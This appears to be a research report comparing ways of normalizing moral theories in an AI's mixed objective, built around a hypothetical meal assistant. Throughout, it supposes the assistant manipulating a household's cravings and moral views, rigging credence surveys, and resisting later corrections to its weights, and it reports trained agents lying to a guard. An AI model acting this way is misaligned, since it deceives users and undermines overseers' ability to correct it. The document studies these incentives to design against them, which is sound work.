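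MacAskill and colleagues also consider treating an absolutist theory as a bare ranking, with no fact about how much worse lying is than failing to save a life. They would then use the Borda rule, a voting method that scores options by their rank. If the meal assistant's designer treated both components this way, p* would be 2/3 whether P gave the chicken 100 points or a million. But the assistant would ignore how much the household preferred one honest dinner to another. MacAskill and colleagues intend the method for theories that provide nothing more than a ranking, whereas P also represents how strong the household's preferences are.

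### Where the rate could come from

Two theories sometimes share a part that fixes the exchange rate between their scores. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian theory that counts only humans with one that counts all sentient creatures and values an animal life at half a human one. Both theories value humans in the same way, so it is natural to give 100 humans a score of 100 on each. Adding 800 animals then leaves the score at 100 on the humans-only theory and raises it to 500 on the other.

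The meal assistant's R counts only animal suffering and its P counts only human satisfaction, so they have no such overlap. A designer could create one by adding human enjoyment to R and requiring R and P to give an enjoyed curry the same value. That would supply a k, but R might then also count enjoyment of the fried chicken as a benefit, which would make R weigh less heavily against the manipulation.

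For theories without a shared part, MacAskill and colleagues propose a universal scale. They treat choiceworthiness as a quantity that options really have, much as objects have mass. Two theories can then agree on every ranking and every ratio even if everything matters twice as much according to one of them. Choosing k means deciding which of these amplified versions deserves the most credence. They would decide this as moral philosophers usually do, using intuitions about cases and theoretical arguments. So there may be a true exchange rate, but the designer would still have to estimate it from human judgement.

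A designer who is unsure of the rate could average the candidates, but would first have to decide which component has the stable unit. This decision can determine whether the assistant manipulates. In this report's own example, k is equally likely to be 1 or 20, and p = 0.5. If the designer holds the unit of P fixed, the average k is 10.5, and the assistant orders lentils. If the designer holds the unit of R fixed instead, the quantity to average is 1/k, the value of a unit of P in units of R. Its average is 0.525, which corresponds to a k of about 1.9, and the assistant manipulates.

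Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, argues that whether someone can compare two moral theories depends on the source of her uncertainty. A person torn between her own intuitions may be able to construct both hypotheses using the same unit of value, whereas a person torn between two philosophers' published views has no obvious way to find an exchange rate between them.

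In Aboodi's example, a woman called Inti wants to eat a fish but can't decide whether animal suffering matters much. Assuming it is negligible, she scores eating the fish at 1 and avoiding it at −1. She then assumes that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and scores both options again in the same unit. Avoiding the fish still scores −1, because going without something she craves is just as frustrating as before, but eating it now scores −6. If she gives the two assumptions equal credence, eating has an expected score of −2.5 and avoiding has −1, so she doesn't eat the fish.

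Makins would replace choiceworthiness, the value a theory gives to an option, with how strongly the person would desire the option if the theory were true. The comparisons are then all between one person's desires, so there are no separate scales to reconcile. Some decision theorists doubt that desires under different suppositions are comparable. Makins replies that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

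This approach also limits swamping, because Makins's account of rationality doesn't require a person's desires to grow in proportion to a theory's stakes. But for a mixed objective, the approach removes much of the reason for including R. The designer added R so that animal suffering would count even if nobody cared about it. If k depends on how much the household would care, an indifferent household can reduce the weight of R to almost nothing.

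*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* suggests getting a common scale from human experts. The experts could either give choiceworthiness values directly or say what an agent should do in various cases, which would let researchers infer the scale. The paper connects the second approach with work by the philosopher Stefan Riedener. Either way, the scale would depend on human attitudes that an AI might be able to influence.

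### When the AI can influence the rate or the credences

Inti measures both hypotheses against the frustration of going without something she craves, and an AI could strengthen that craving. Suppose her score of −6 for eating the fish consists of 1 for the pleasure and −7 for the wrongness. If an AI doubles the craving, so that the pleasure and the frustration both count for 2, this report calculates an expected score of −1.5 for eating the fish and −2 for avoiding it. She now eats the fish, although her moral views and credences have not changed.

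The meal assistant could influence k in a similar way if its designer derived k from how much the household would care about animals, supposing their suffering mattered. At p = 0.5 and k = 5, ordering lentils scores 28. If the assistant can rely on the later value of k being used, it could first persuade the household to take animal suffering far more seriously. At k = 20, the same lentils score 103, far more than any manipulation paired with fried chicken. The assistant would do this to raise the score, whether or not its arguments were sound, though the campaign might seem benign.

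The direction in which the assistant would push the household's preferences depends on an arbitrary constant in R's scores. Subtracting 20 from all of them makes no difference to the choice if k is fixed, but it reverses the incentive if the assistant can influence k. All of R's scores on this menu are then negative, so every option scores higher overall when k is lower. The assistant would try to make the household indifferent to animals and then sell it the chicken.

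The assistant can influence credences in the same way if they come from a survey of the people concerned. Suppose the original scores apply, k = 5, and half the respondents favour the preference component, so p = 0.5. The assistant then does best by ordering lentils, which scores 28. If it could first raise that share of respondents above 52%, the fried-chicken campaign would score more than 28. The assistant could produce this small shift in opinion without giving anyone a better argument. Such a survey is riggable in Armstrong and colleagues' sense.

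The agents in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* could not manipulate their credences in moral theories, which were set from outside and stayed fixed throughout each episode. A designer can change the credences later, when opinions change, without retraining the agent. But if further training rewarded an agent across such changes, and its actions affected them, it could learn to cause the changes that raised its score.

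One remedy is to score every plan using the values of k and p at the time the system makes the plan, so that the system gains nothing by changing them. But the system may then have a reason to resist later corrections to k or p. A future version with different values would make worse choices as judged by the current values, even if the designer had good grounds for the change.

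## Range normalization

A designer who doesn't want the exchange rate to depend on anyone's attitudes can calculate it from the scores alone. The simplest way is range normalization, which gives every theory the same range by setting its worst option to 0 and its best to 1, while the others keep their relative positions in between.

Ted Lockhart proposed this rule for moral uncertainty in 2000 and called it the "principle of equity among moral theories". He applied it separately to each situation an agent faces, which makes it a narrow method. Economists already had the same idea, called the zero-one rule, for comparing how well different people's preferences are satisfied. In a mixed objective, the rule makes the threshold for manipulation almost independent of both how strong a craving the system can create and how severely the moral theory condemns the manipulation.

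### A limit on payoffs and penalties

On the meal assistant's menu, P runs from 0 for doing nothing to 100 for the fried-chicken campaign, and R runs from −10 for the campaign to 10 for the lentils. The ranges are 100 and 20, so k is 5 and p* is 0.515, compared with 0.175 at k = 1. These and all later figures for the meal assistant are this report's own calculations.

The campaign is the worst option on R and the lentils are the best, so switching from the lentils to the campaign loses the full range of 1 on R's rescaled scores. The switch gains 0.94 on P, because the lentils already score 0.06. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 0.94), or 0.515. No gain can exceed 1, so the threshold cannot fall below 0.5 as long as the manipulation is the worst option on R.

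If the assistant learned to create a craving worth 1,000 instead of 100, k would rise to 50 and p* would fall only to 0.502, whereas it would fall to 0.020 if k were fixed at 1. Under range normalization, P's range grows in proportion to the payoff, so the campaign still scores 1.

The same limit applies to penalties. Suppose the designer lowers R's score for the campaign from −10 to −1,000. R's range grows to 1,010, k drops to 0.099, and p* rises only from 0.515 to 0.526. No penalty can raise p* above 0.527, whereas at k = 1 a score of −1,000 raises it to 0.918. Under range normalization, a larger penalty can therefore barely strengthen a ban on manipulation.

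The larger penalty barely affects manipulation, but it almost stops animal suffering from influencing the choice between honest dinners, which is probably not what the designer wants. It stretches R's scale, so the two points by which the lentils beat the curry shrink from a tenth of that scale to about a five-hundredth. As a result, the assistant prefers curry to lentils whenever p is above 0.05, whereas with the original penalty p had to be above 0.71.

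### Options that nobody chooses

At p = 0.5, the availability of the fried-chicken campaign switches the assistant's choice from curry to lentils, because the campaign stretches the two scales by different amounts. Without the campaign, the curry beats the lentils by 0.4 on the rescaled P and loses to them by 0.2 on the rescaled R. With it, the curry's advantage on P shrinks to 0.04, because the household's ordinary tastes are small on this scale compared with the craving that the assistant could have created. The lentils' advantage on R shrinks only to 0.1.

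This may be welcome, since a more dangerous assistant pays more attention to morality, but an unchosen option can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a supplier begins to offer foie gras, which the household dislikes and which scores 0 on P and −100 on R. Nobody would order it under either component, but it widens R's range from 20 to 110, which lowers k to 0.91 and p* to 0.16. At p = 0.5, the assistant now runs the fried-chicken campaign, because the campaign is no longer close to the worst available option.

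Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that Lockhart's rule makes the ranking of two actions depend on which other actions are available. This objection alone may not be decisive, since every normalization that satisfies the Pareto principle has the same dependence unless it lets one theory dictate the outcome (*Intertheoretic utility comparison*). Sepielli's further objection is harder to dismiss. As Tarsney explains it in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, the rule compares the same two theories inconsistently from one situation to the next, so it can require an agent to knowingly choose a course of action that is worse than an alternative according to every theory.

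The meal assistant can run into this within two days. On Monday it can't manipulate anyone, so k is 1 and it orders the curry (10 on P, 8 on R) over the lentils (6 and 10). On Tuesday the campaign is possible, so k is 5. The honest dinners that day are a pasta (10 and 8.5) and a bean salad (5 and 10), and at p = 0.5 the assistant orders the salad. Curry and salad total 15 on P and 18 on R, while lentils and pasta would have scored higher on both, with 16 and 18.5. The assistant gave up 2 points of R for 4 of P on Monday, then 5 points of P for 1.5 of R on Tuesday, only because the possibility of manipulation had raised k.

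Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, constructs a case in which the credences change as well. An agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to hear news that will slightly favour one of them. It will then choose between an option that scores 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and an option that scores 4 on both. When two theories disagree about two options, rescaling gives each theory's preferred option a 1 and the other a 0, so the rule always selects what the more credible theory recommends. If the news moves the credences from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, following the rule has an expected value of 3.4 on each theory, compared with 4 for always choosing the option that scores 4 on both.

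An agent could avoid the loss by measuring the ranges over all the plans available to it at the start. Gustafsson rejects this because the right choice would then depend on options that the agent can no longer reach. If the meal assistant set its scale on Monday for the whole week, Friday's dinner would depend partly on a campaign whose deadline had passed on Wednesday. This result is odd for a human decision-maker, but a designer may accept it, since slightly odd menus are better than a week of dinners that are worse on both components.

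### What the range covers

Sepielli also considered, but did not endorse, a version that measures each theory's range over all conceivable situations. This fixed scale removes the inconsistency between Monday and Tuesday. But many theories have no best or worst conceivable option. Gustafsson points out that under total utilitarianism, there is always a possible option with more happiness. The range is then infinite, and the method cannot be applied.

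Even finite extremes can distort the result. Suppose the household could conceivably have a craving worth 1,000, but the assistant can bring about only the one worth 100. If P's range is 1,000 and R's is still 20, k is 50 and p* is 0.914. Suppose instead that P's range is 100, but R's worst conceivable outcome is a cruelty that scores −1,000 and that no supplier sells. Then p* is 0.021. The assistant has the same options in both cases, so whether it manipulates depends on outcomes it can't bring about.

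In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Stuart Armstrong instead measures the range over the expected scores of the agent's policies, which are complete plans for how to act. Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of creating a craving worth 1,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected score on P is 10, the same as the curry's, so it doesn't widen the range. A range over conceivable outcomes would include the full 1,000.

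A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the best and worst cases may still be far from anything the agent will do, and proposed making one dollar equally valuable under every theory. Armstrong replied that a dollar's value reflects only a theory's local properties, so two nearly identical theories could get very different weights. The commenter then found a worse problem, which arises when a theory has diminishing returns. Spending less on such a theory raises the value of its next dollar. The rule then reduces the theory's weight, so the agent spends even less on it, until the theory gets nothing.

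The choice between conceivable outcomes and achievable policies also determines how the incentive changes as a system becomes more capable. A range over policies grows with the system's abilities, so p* stays close to 0.5 whether the assistant can create a craving worth 100 or 1,000. With P's range fixed at 1,000, p* falls from 0.914 to 0.502 as the assistant's best campaign improves from 100 to 1,000. The fixed range therefore protects people better than the policy range when the assistant is a weak manipulator, but this advantage mostly disappears as the assistant improves. If the assistant's abilities exceed what the designer thought conceivable, p* falls below 0.5.

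### Measuring from the mean

The zero-one rule uses each theory's best and worst options to set the scale. The economist Amartya Sen called its fairness dubious because other rules are just as symmetrical. For example, one could give the worst option 0 and make the scores of all the options add up to 1. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* points out that if every theory ranks the same number of options, Sen's alternative makes the distance from the mean to the worst option equal across theories. Sepielli asks why one shouldn't equalize the distance from the mean to the best option instead.

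On the meal assistant's menu, these rules give quite different results. The mean score is 29 on P and 2 on R. Equalizing the distance from the mean to the best score, which is 71 on P and 8 on R, gives a k of 8.9. Equalizing the distance from the mean to the worst score, which is 29 on P and 12 on R, gives a k of 2.4. The table shows the resulting thresholds for the original menu and for menus that change only the payoff or only the penalty for manipulation.

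| Distance made equal | Original menu | Craving worth 1,000 | R's score for the campaign is −1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst to best (range) | 0.515 | 0.502 | 0.526 |
| Mean to best | 0.654 | 0.652 | 0.757 |
| Mean to worst | 0.340 | 0.299 | 0.301 |

All three rules limit the effect of a stronger craving, but they differ more in how they respond to the larger penalty. Under mean-to-worst scaling, the larger penalty lowers the threshold, so condemning manipulation more harshly makes the assistant more willing to manipulate. A single terrible option pulls R's mean down only about a quarter of the way from the best score to the worst, because the other three options stay near the top. This leaves a very large distance between the mean and the worst score, so the rule shrinks all of R's scores.

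Of the three rules, Armstrong finds mean-to-best scaling the most appealing. The mean is what an agent would achieve by choosing its policy at random, and the best is what it would achieve by pursuing the goal perfectly. In a sense, the agent's whole job is to move the outcome from the mean to the best. The worst outcome has no comparable role. Armstrong doesn't see why the outcome a theory ranks worst should affect the theory's weight, and he suspects that letting it do so exposes the agent to extortion. The foie gras example shows how this might work, since anyone who can add a terrible option to the menu can reduce R's influence. He finds no meaningful interpretation of mean-to-worst scaling, which measures only the distance between a random policy and the worst outcome.

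Despite these doubts, Armstrong concludes that the range has the best formal properties. It gives a theory and its exact opposite the same scale, whereas the two mean-based rules usually do not. It also stays the same when someone lists an option twice, while the mean can shift.

*Statistical normalization methods* uses a similar symmetry test to answer Sen and Sepielli. It calls a theory top-heavy if most options are near its best score and a few are far below, and bottom-heavy if most are near its worst score and a few are far above. Each kind is the other turned upside down, so an even-handed rule should treat differences of the same size alike on both. Scaling by the range treats the two kinds equally, whereas mean-to-best scaling gives more weight to top-heavy theories and mean-to-worst scaling gives more to bottom-heavy ones.

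This bias explains much of the spread in the table. A component that contains one hugely rewarding manipulation is bottom-heavy, and a moral theory with one severe prohibition is top-heavy. A designer worried about manipulation might prefer mean-to-best scaling for that reason. But the bias is general, so the rule would also favor any other prohibition in the objective, including a misguided one.

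### Do equal ranges give theories an equal say?

The case for the range as a measure of influence rests on what *Statistical normalization methods* calls the principle of equal say, that theories with equal credence should have, in some sense, equal influence over the agent's decisions. One way to make this precise is to measure how far a theory's scores are from complete indifference, at which it would have no influence. If the distance is the largest gap on any single option, equal say requires equal ranges. On the meal assistant's menu, the indifferent theory closest to P scores everything at 50, and the largest gap is 50, half of P's range. Other measures of distance lead to other rules, such as equal variance for straight-line distance.

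Sepielli (2006), in *Review of Ted Lockhart, Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, doubts that theories should have equal influence on every occasion, since far more may be at stake according to one theory than another. Suppose the assistant's only options are to order a curry the household loves or one it hates, and the hated one involves trivially less suffering. Lockhart's rule stretches both differences to the full scale, so at p = 0.49 the assistant orders the hated curry.

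A broad rule answers this objection because it lets a theory have high stakes in one decision and low stakes in another. *Statistical normalization methods* prefers broad rules partly for this reason, and partly because every narrow statistical rule can lead to cycles, in which an agent should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. But broad rules are hard to use, because one has to know roughly where an option falls among all the options the agent might ever face, and people often have little idea.

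Sepielli's objection can also be raised against the principle of equal say. It is unclear how anyone could be unfair to a theory, as opposed to a person. If a theory implies that little is at stake, representing it that way isn't unfair to it. The defense is that a principle like equal say is needed to prevent fanaticism. That is a reason to limit how much any theory can influence a decision, but it doesn't show that equalizing the theories' ranges is the right way to do so.

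*Statistical normalization methods* rejects range normalization because it ignores everything between the extremes. In the paper's example, Sophie has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism whose values are bounded, from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that sorts nearly all options into permitted and forbidden. She could save her family by lying to a murderer at her door. If the two theories' ranges are set equal, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people to live in agony is on the utilitarian one. So she must not lie, even if her credence in absolutism falls to 0.000001%.

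For the meal assistant, the same bias would strengthen a ban on manipulation. Suppose R scores every manipulative option −1,000 and every honest one 0, and P's range over all the decisions the assistant might face is 1,000. The fried-chicken campaign then loses R's whole scale and gains at most 0.1 on P, so p* is about 0.91. Making the penalty ten times larger still wouldn't change p*. The ban is strong because R's scores depend only on whether an option is manipulative. If the designer added to R a grave wrong that scored −100,000, the penalty for manipulation would shrink to a hundredth of R's scale and p* would fall to about 0.09.

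For comparisons between people, range normalization can be defended without appealing to equal say or fairness. Daniel Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, considers the view that a person's welfare is the satisfaction of their preferences. On this view, two people who are each at the bottom of their own ranking must be equally badly off, because neither has any preferences satisfied. The same reasoning applies at the top. Hausman concludes that if preferences can be represented on a bounded scale, the zero-one rule is the only correct way to compare how well satisfied they are. Weintraub's reply, which has the same title, argues that Hausman's arguments for this conclusion fail.

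Even if Hausman is right, his argument doesn't justify equal ranges for P and R. It depends on welfare being only a position in a ranking, but R measures animal suffering, and the worst outcome on one moral theory can be a trivial harm while the worst on another is a catastrophe. His argument applies more directly to comparing the household's present preferences with its manipulated ones, if each set has its own range.

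Hausman doesn't recommend the rule as a guide to welfare. Someone with modest wants and someone with extravagant ones don't seem equally well off just because each is at the same point on their own scale, and he takes this as evidence against identifying welfare with preference satisfaction. His scale also covers everything a person has conceived of, feasible or not, so people who can imagine great bliss score lower. A household whose worst dinner scores 0 and whose actual dinner scores 10 is 10% satisfied if it can imagine a dinner worth 100, and 50% satisfied if the best it can imagine is worth 20. An assistant that scored P in this way could get a high score by keeping the household from hearing about better food.

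## Variance normalization

Range normalization uses only the scores of each theory's best and worst options, whereas variance normalization uses the scores of all of them. A theory's variance is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, and its standard deviation is the square root of the variance. Dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation gives every theory the same variance. Statisticians do much the same to compare marks from different exams. In the formula k = s_P/s_R, s_P and s_R are now standard deviations.

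On the meal assistant's menu, P's scores have a mean of 29 and a standard deviation of 41.1, and R's have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 7.9. This gives k = 5.2 and p* = 0.526, slightly above the p* of 0.515 under range normalization. At p = 0.5, the assistant orders lentils.

On such a small menu, variance normalization limits payoffs and penalties about as tightly as range normalization does. Raising the craving's value from 100 to 1,000 lowers p* only to 0.524. Lowering R's score for the fried-chicken campaign from −10 to −1,000 also lowers p* slightly, to 0.514. This penalty increases R's standard deviation proportionally more than it increases the loss from switching from the lentils to the campaign, so that loss falls from 2.54 standard deviations to 2.32, and the threshold against the lentils drops from 0.526 to 0.504. The curry is now the hardest alternative to beat. Switching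 from it to the campaign loses 2.314 standard deviations on R and gains 2.187 on P, which gives the threshold of 0.514. As under range normalization, the penalty also shrinks the difference between the honest dinners. The assistant now prefers curry to lentils at any p above 0.045, rather than only above 0.72.

When a menu has only two options, the two methods always agree. Gustafsson's sequence of choices, in which an agent does worse according to every theory than it could have done, is therefore a problem for variance normalization too.

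### Two arguments for equal variance

The main argument for variance normalization is that it gives theories with equal credence equal influence. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, defines equal influence precisely in two ways and argues that the most natural version of each leads to equal variance.

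One way to measure a theory's influence is to plot its scores as a point. If there are two options, a theory that scores them 3 and 4 goes at (3, 4). Theories that are indifferent between the options all lie on the diagonal, so a theory's distance from the diagonal measures its influence. The same construction works for any finite number of options, with one dimension for each.

Measured in a straight line, this distance is the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of options. The paper leaves out the square root, which doesn't affect the comparison because it is the same for every theory. Equal distances therefore require equal standard deviations. On the meal assistant's menu, the indifferent theory closest to P scores every option at 29 and is 82.3 away from P. The one closest to R scores every option at 2 and is 15.7 away from R. The ratio of the distances is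 again 5.2.

Measuring distance by the largest gap on any single option leads to range normalization instead, and measuring it by the sum of the gaps leads to a rule that equalizes the average distance from the median score. Straight-line distance is the only measure in this family that treats all directions in the space alike. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord grant that this symmetry doesn't make it obviously correct, and they don't base their conclusion on the geometry alone.

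Their other argument uses the concept of voting power, which is the chance that a voter decides an election if all the ways the others could vote are equally likely. Credence in a theory works like a number of votes. Suppose we don't know how credence is divided among the theories, and we add a tiny amount to one of them. Theories have an equal say if the expected improvement in the decision, measured by the scores of the theory that received the extra credence, is the same for every theory.

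The extra credence changes the decision only if two options were almost tied. Suppose the theory scores A above B. The larger the gap, the more the extra credence helps A, so the chance that A overtakes B is proportional to the gap. If A overtakes B, the outcome improves by the same gap. The expected improvement is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and adding this up over all pairs of options gives a multiple of the variance. Because a theory's unit is arbitrary, the argument also requires that the improvement be measured on the same scale the agent uses to choose.

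If we counted only the chance of changing the decision and not the size of the improvement, the difference between two options would not be squared. Equal say would then require the average absolute difference to be the same for every theory. The paper argues for including the size because, under a utilitarian theory, changing a decision about whether to prick someone with a pin matters much less than changing a decision about whether to let a million people die.

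The proof assumes that shuffling the labels of the options leaves the probabilities unchanged, and that the chance of an option being available doesn't depend on which others are. Further assumptions keep the probabilities smooth, spread out and finite. The meal assistant's designer knows too much to fit these assumptions. There are only two components, their weights are known, and a campaign for fried chicken is possible only when someone sells fried chicken. The designer could still adopt equal variance as a standard of neutrality before looking at any particular decision.

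On the meal assistant's menu, the squared gaps between the campaign and the other three options make up 99.4% of P's total and 83% of R's. Equalizing the variances therefore mainly balances the influence of P and R on whether to manipulate. P has much less influence than R on the choice between curry and lentils.

MacAskill and colleagues, who call the method variance voting, recommend it only for theories that have no common unit. Their example is utilitarianism and prioritarianism, a theory that gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. On both theories, saving two people with identical lives is twice as good as saving one, but this doesn't fix an exchange rate between the theories, because the rate would depend on whose lives were at stake. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years each, and the prioritarian theory values a life at the square root of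 its length. If both are 16, saving the second person adds √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian theory and 9 on the utilitarian one. If both are 64, it adds about 0.5 and 9. P and R lack even the apparent agreement that these two theories have.

### When one option stands out

With four options, variance and range normalization give almost the same threshold. With more options they can differ widely. Suppose there are n options, and P scores the campaign at 1 and everything else at 0. The mean is 1/n and the standard deviation is √(n−1)/n, so the campaign's lead over the other options is

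lead = n/√(n−1) standard deviations

Variance normalization divides the values a person assigns to options by their standard deviation. If the person craves one option and values the others equally, the craved option's normalized lead is 2.3 with four options and about 10 with 100. The strength of the craving makes no difference, because it increases the lead and the standard deviation by the same factor.

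Now suppose R spreads the same options evenly from best to worst, with the campaign at the bottom. The distance from top to bottom is 2.7 standard deviations for four options and 3.4 for 100, and it never exceeds 3.5. With 100 options, switching from R's best option to the campaign gains 10.05 standard deviations on P and loses 3.43 on R, so

p* = 3.43/(3.43 + 10.05) = 0.25

Under range normalization, the gain and the loss are both 1, and p* is 0.50 for any number of options. Under variance normalization, p* is 0.54 with four options, drops below 0.50 at nine and reaches 0.10 at 1,000. Adding harmless dinners to the menu therefore makes the assistant more willing to manipulate, even though the dinners don't change what the campaign does to anyone.

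The two other rules derived from the equal-say arguments are even more sensitive to a single outlier. The table gives this report's own calculations for all four.

| What the rule equalizes | p* on the original menu | p* if the campaign is P's one outlier among 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.515 | 0.50 |
| Variance | 0.526 | 0.25 |
| Average difference between two options | 0.487 | 0.06 |
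| Average distance from the median | 0.441 | 0.04 |

The incentive to manipulate depends on how rare such payoffs are among the options. Suppose R's ten worst options out of the 100 all create equally strong cravings. Each then scores only 3.3 standard deviations above the honest dinners, and p* rises to 0.48. An assistant with ten ways to manipulate the household therefore has a weaker incentive to do so than an assistant with one.

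The effect is reversed if the campaign is R's outlier instead. Suppose R scores the campaign as a catastrophe and all the other options equally, while P spaces the options evenly with the campaign at the top. Switching to the campaign from the dinner that P ranks lowest then gains 3.43 standard deviations under P and loses 10.05 under R. The campaign beats that dinner only if p is above 0.75, compared with 0.50 under range normalization. If the whole menu is available, the assistant can order the dinner that P ranks second, which is almost as good as the campaign under P. This raises p* to 0.997, only slightly above the 0.990 under range normalization.

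If the campaign is the only outlier on both components, the two leads are equal and p* is 0.50. The original menu is close to this case, so the two methods barely differ there.

A ban on manipulation may not make the campaign an outlier on R. The shortest possible distance between a theory's best and worst options is two standard deviations, which occurs when the theory divides the options into two equal groups. This is how variance normalization prevents Sophie's tiny credence in absolutism from stopping her from lying to a murderer. But it also weakens a ban that covers many options. Suppose R forbids half of the 100 options, including the campaign, and makes no other distinctions, while the campaign is still P's only outlier. Then p* is 2/(2 + 10.05), or 0.17, compared with 0.50 under range normalization. Counterintuitively, the designer could strengthen the ban on the campaign by having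 R forbid fewer options.

### How to count the options

The threshold depends on the number of options, so it also depends on what counts as a separate option. Suppose the kitchen can serve the curry and the lentils in bowls of four colours, and the colour makes no difference under either P or R. If we count each colour separately, the menu grows from four options to ten, k falls from 5.2 to 4.6 and p* falls from 0.526 to 0.494. At p = 0.5, counting the colours separately therefore leads the assistant to run the fried-chicken campaign, which it would not otherwise do.

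In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong shows that duplicates can change every normalization he considers except the range. He also proves that irrelevant distinctions lower the variance but leave the highest, lowest and mean scores unchanged. He measures spread over plans, which can depend on anything the agent observes before it acts, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal. If the ink can be red or blue, a plan contains one choice for each colour, and its expected score is the average of the two choices' scores. These averages vary less than the scores of single choices.

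Irrelevant details can change k if they split only some decisions. If they split all decisions in the same way, P's and R's standard deviations would shrink together and k would not change. Suppose the campaign is possible on half of all days, and on those days the assistant first sees a brochure printed in one of ten equally likely colours. The brochure lowers p* from 0.495 to 0.368. Armstrong considers this a big worry, because it means a designer can't ignore details that are irrelevant under every theory.

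One reply is to weight options by probability instead of counting them equally. If the curry comes in four colours, the four versions share the weight the curry had before, so the variance doesn't change. *Statistical normalization methods* takes these weights from the agent's fundamental prior. MacAskill and colleagues add that such weights let variance normalization handle many theories with no best or worst option.

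Gustafsson accepts that this works when someone divides an existing option into several versions, but objects that it doesn't work when someone adds a duplicate. If a second kitchen starts offering an identical curry, the two curries together have more prior weight than the first had alone, so the variance over the available options can change. He also finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on her past priors, and cites Pivato's complaint that the measure is ad hoc.

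The prior also affects the incentive to manipulate, so it matters even to a designer who would accept an ad hoc measure that makes the system behave well. Suppose the designer uses the broad version of the method, with a prior under which the campaign is possible in 1% of decisions and the rest offer only the three honest options. Then k is 1.33 and p* is 0.22. If the campaign is possible in 10% of decisions, p* is 0.38. So the less often a designer expects the system to have a chance to manipulate, the less the method restrains it when it gets one. At p = 0.5 and an expected frequency of 1%, the assistant serves curry on ordinary days and starts the campaign as soon as it can. An expected range has the same weakness, with a p* of 0.19 at 1%.

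No one can list every plan available to a capable agent. A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests that variance may therefore be the best choice, since one can estimate it from a sample. But a sample can easily miss a rare option that accounts for most of the variance. If the designer samples only the three honest options, equally often, k is 0.95 and p* is 0.17.

Another comment proposes calculating the spread over plans chosen by picking a theory at random and taking the plan it ranks highest. On the meal assistant's menu, this leaves only the lentils and the campaign. The method then gives a k of 4.7 and a p* of exactly 0.5, regardless of how strong the craving is or how many colours of bowl the kitchen has. It avoids the counting problem only by ignoring almost everything on the menu, as range normalization does.

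### Variance voting in trained agents

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, by Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman, turns variance voting into a training algorithm. For each theory, a neural network learns to estimate the total choiceworthiness that will follow from each action. The algorithm subtracts the theory's mean over the actions from each estimate, divides the result by the theory's standard deviation and multiplies it by the credence in that theory. It then adds up the results for each action across theories, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Because the variance is an average over many states, a theory can still have more influence in states where more is at stake according to that theory.

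Ecoffet and Lehman also derive this formula from a voting scheme. Each theory has the same budget, a vote uses up the square of its size, and a theory's votes must be a rescaled version of its scores. Under some simplifying assumptions, the largest votes its budget allows are its scores divided by their standard deviation.

The estimates have to assume that the combined objective will also choose the later actions. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard training method, instead assumes that each theory will get its preferred action at the next step. In the version of the trolley problem with a guard, agents trained with Q-learning often lied to the guard to reach the large man, but then didn't push the man. Lying without pushing is worse than doing nothing according to the deontological theory, and no better according to the utilitarian one. The meal assistant could make the same mistake. If P's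 estimate for the campaign wrongly assumed that P alone would decide what to serve, the assistant could spend weeks creating a craving for fried chicken and then order lentils. Agents trained with the corrected estimates almost never lied without pushing.

Variance voting can also lead to compromises. In one experiment, the agent could push the large man, divert the trolley toward two people or let it hit a larger group. When the credences in the two theories were close, the agent often diverted the trolley, although that option was not ranked first under either theory.

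The "doomsday" experiment tests whether an option that no theory recommends can change the decision. The agent can divert the trolley into one person, let it hit X people or trigger a disaster. The two theories score these options as follows.

| Theory | Divert the trolley | Do nothing | Trigger doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontological | −1 | 0 | −10 |

The agent never triggers doomsday, but when doomsday is available, it does nothing in many settings where it would otherwise divert the trolley. The disaster increases the utilitarian theory's variance more than the deontological theory's, so the utilitarian objection to letting the trolley hit X people has less weight.

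We estimated the size of this effect by treating the problem as a single choice and averaging the variances over values of X from 1 to 10. On this estimate, doomsday makes the utilitarian standard deviation 54 times as large and the deontological one 9 times as large. With ten people on the track and no doomsday, the agent should divert the trolley if its credence in the utilitarian theory is above 0.37. With doomsday, that threshold rises to 0.78. The trained agents choose one movement at a time, so their thresholds may differ.

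The unchosen fried-chicken campaign has the same kind of effect on the meal assistant. It makes P's standard deviation ten times as large but doesn't quite double R's, so at p = 0.5 the assistant switches from curry to lentils. Here this weakens P and protects the household. An unwanted option that scores very low on R has the opposite effect. If the supplier offers foie gras, at 0 on P and −100 on R, p* falls from 0.526 to 0.17, and the assistant runs the campaign.

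One remedy is to delete, before calculating the variances, any option that is worse than some alternative on every theory. This would remove both doomsday and the foie gras. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that it fails if the agent has even a small credence in a third theory that favours doomsday. Even without a third theory, it would not remove the campaign, because P ranks the campaign first.

They also raise the possibility of leaving out actions that the agent's current policy doesn't take. If the meal assistant counted the campaign in the variances only when it was going to choose the campaign, it would have no stable choice at p = 0.5. Without the campaign, k is 0.95 and p* is 0.17, so the assistant chooses the campaign. The campaign then counts toward the variances, which raises k to 5.2 and p* to 0.526, so the assistant goes back to ordering lentils.

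## Bargaining in a moral parliament

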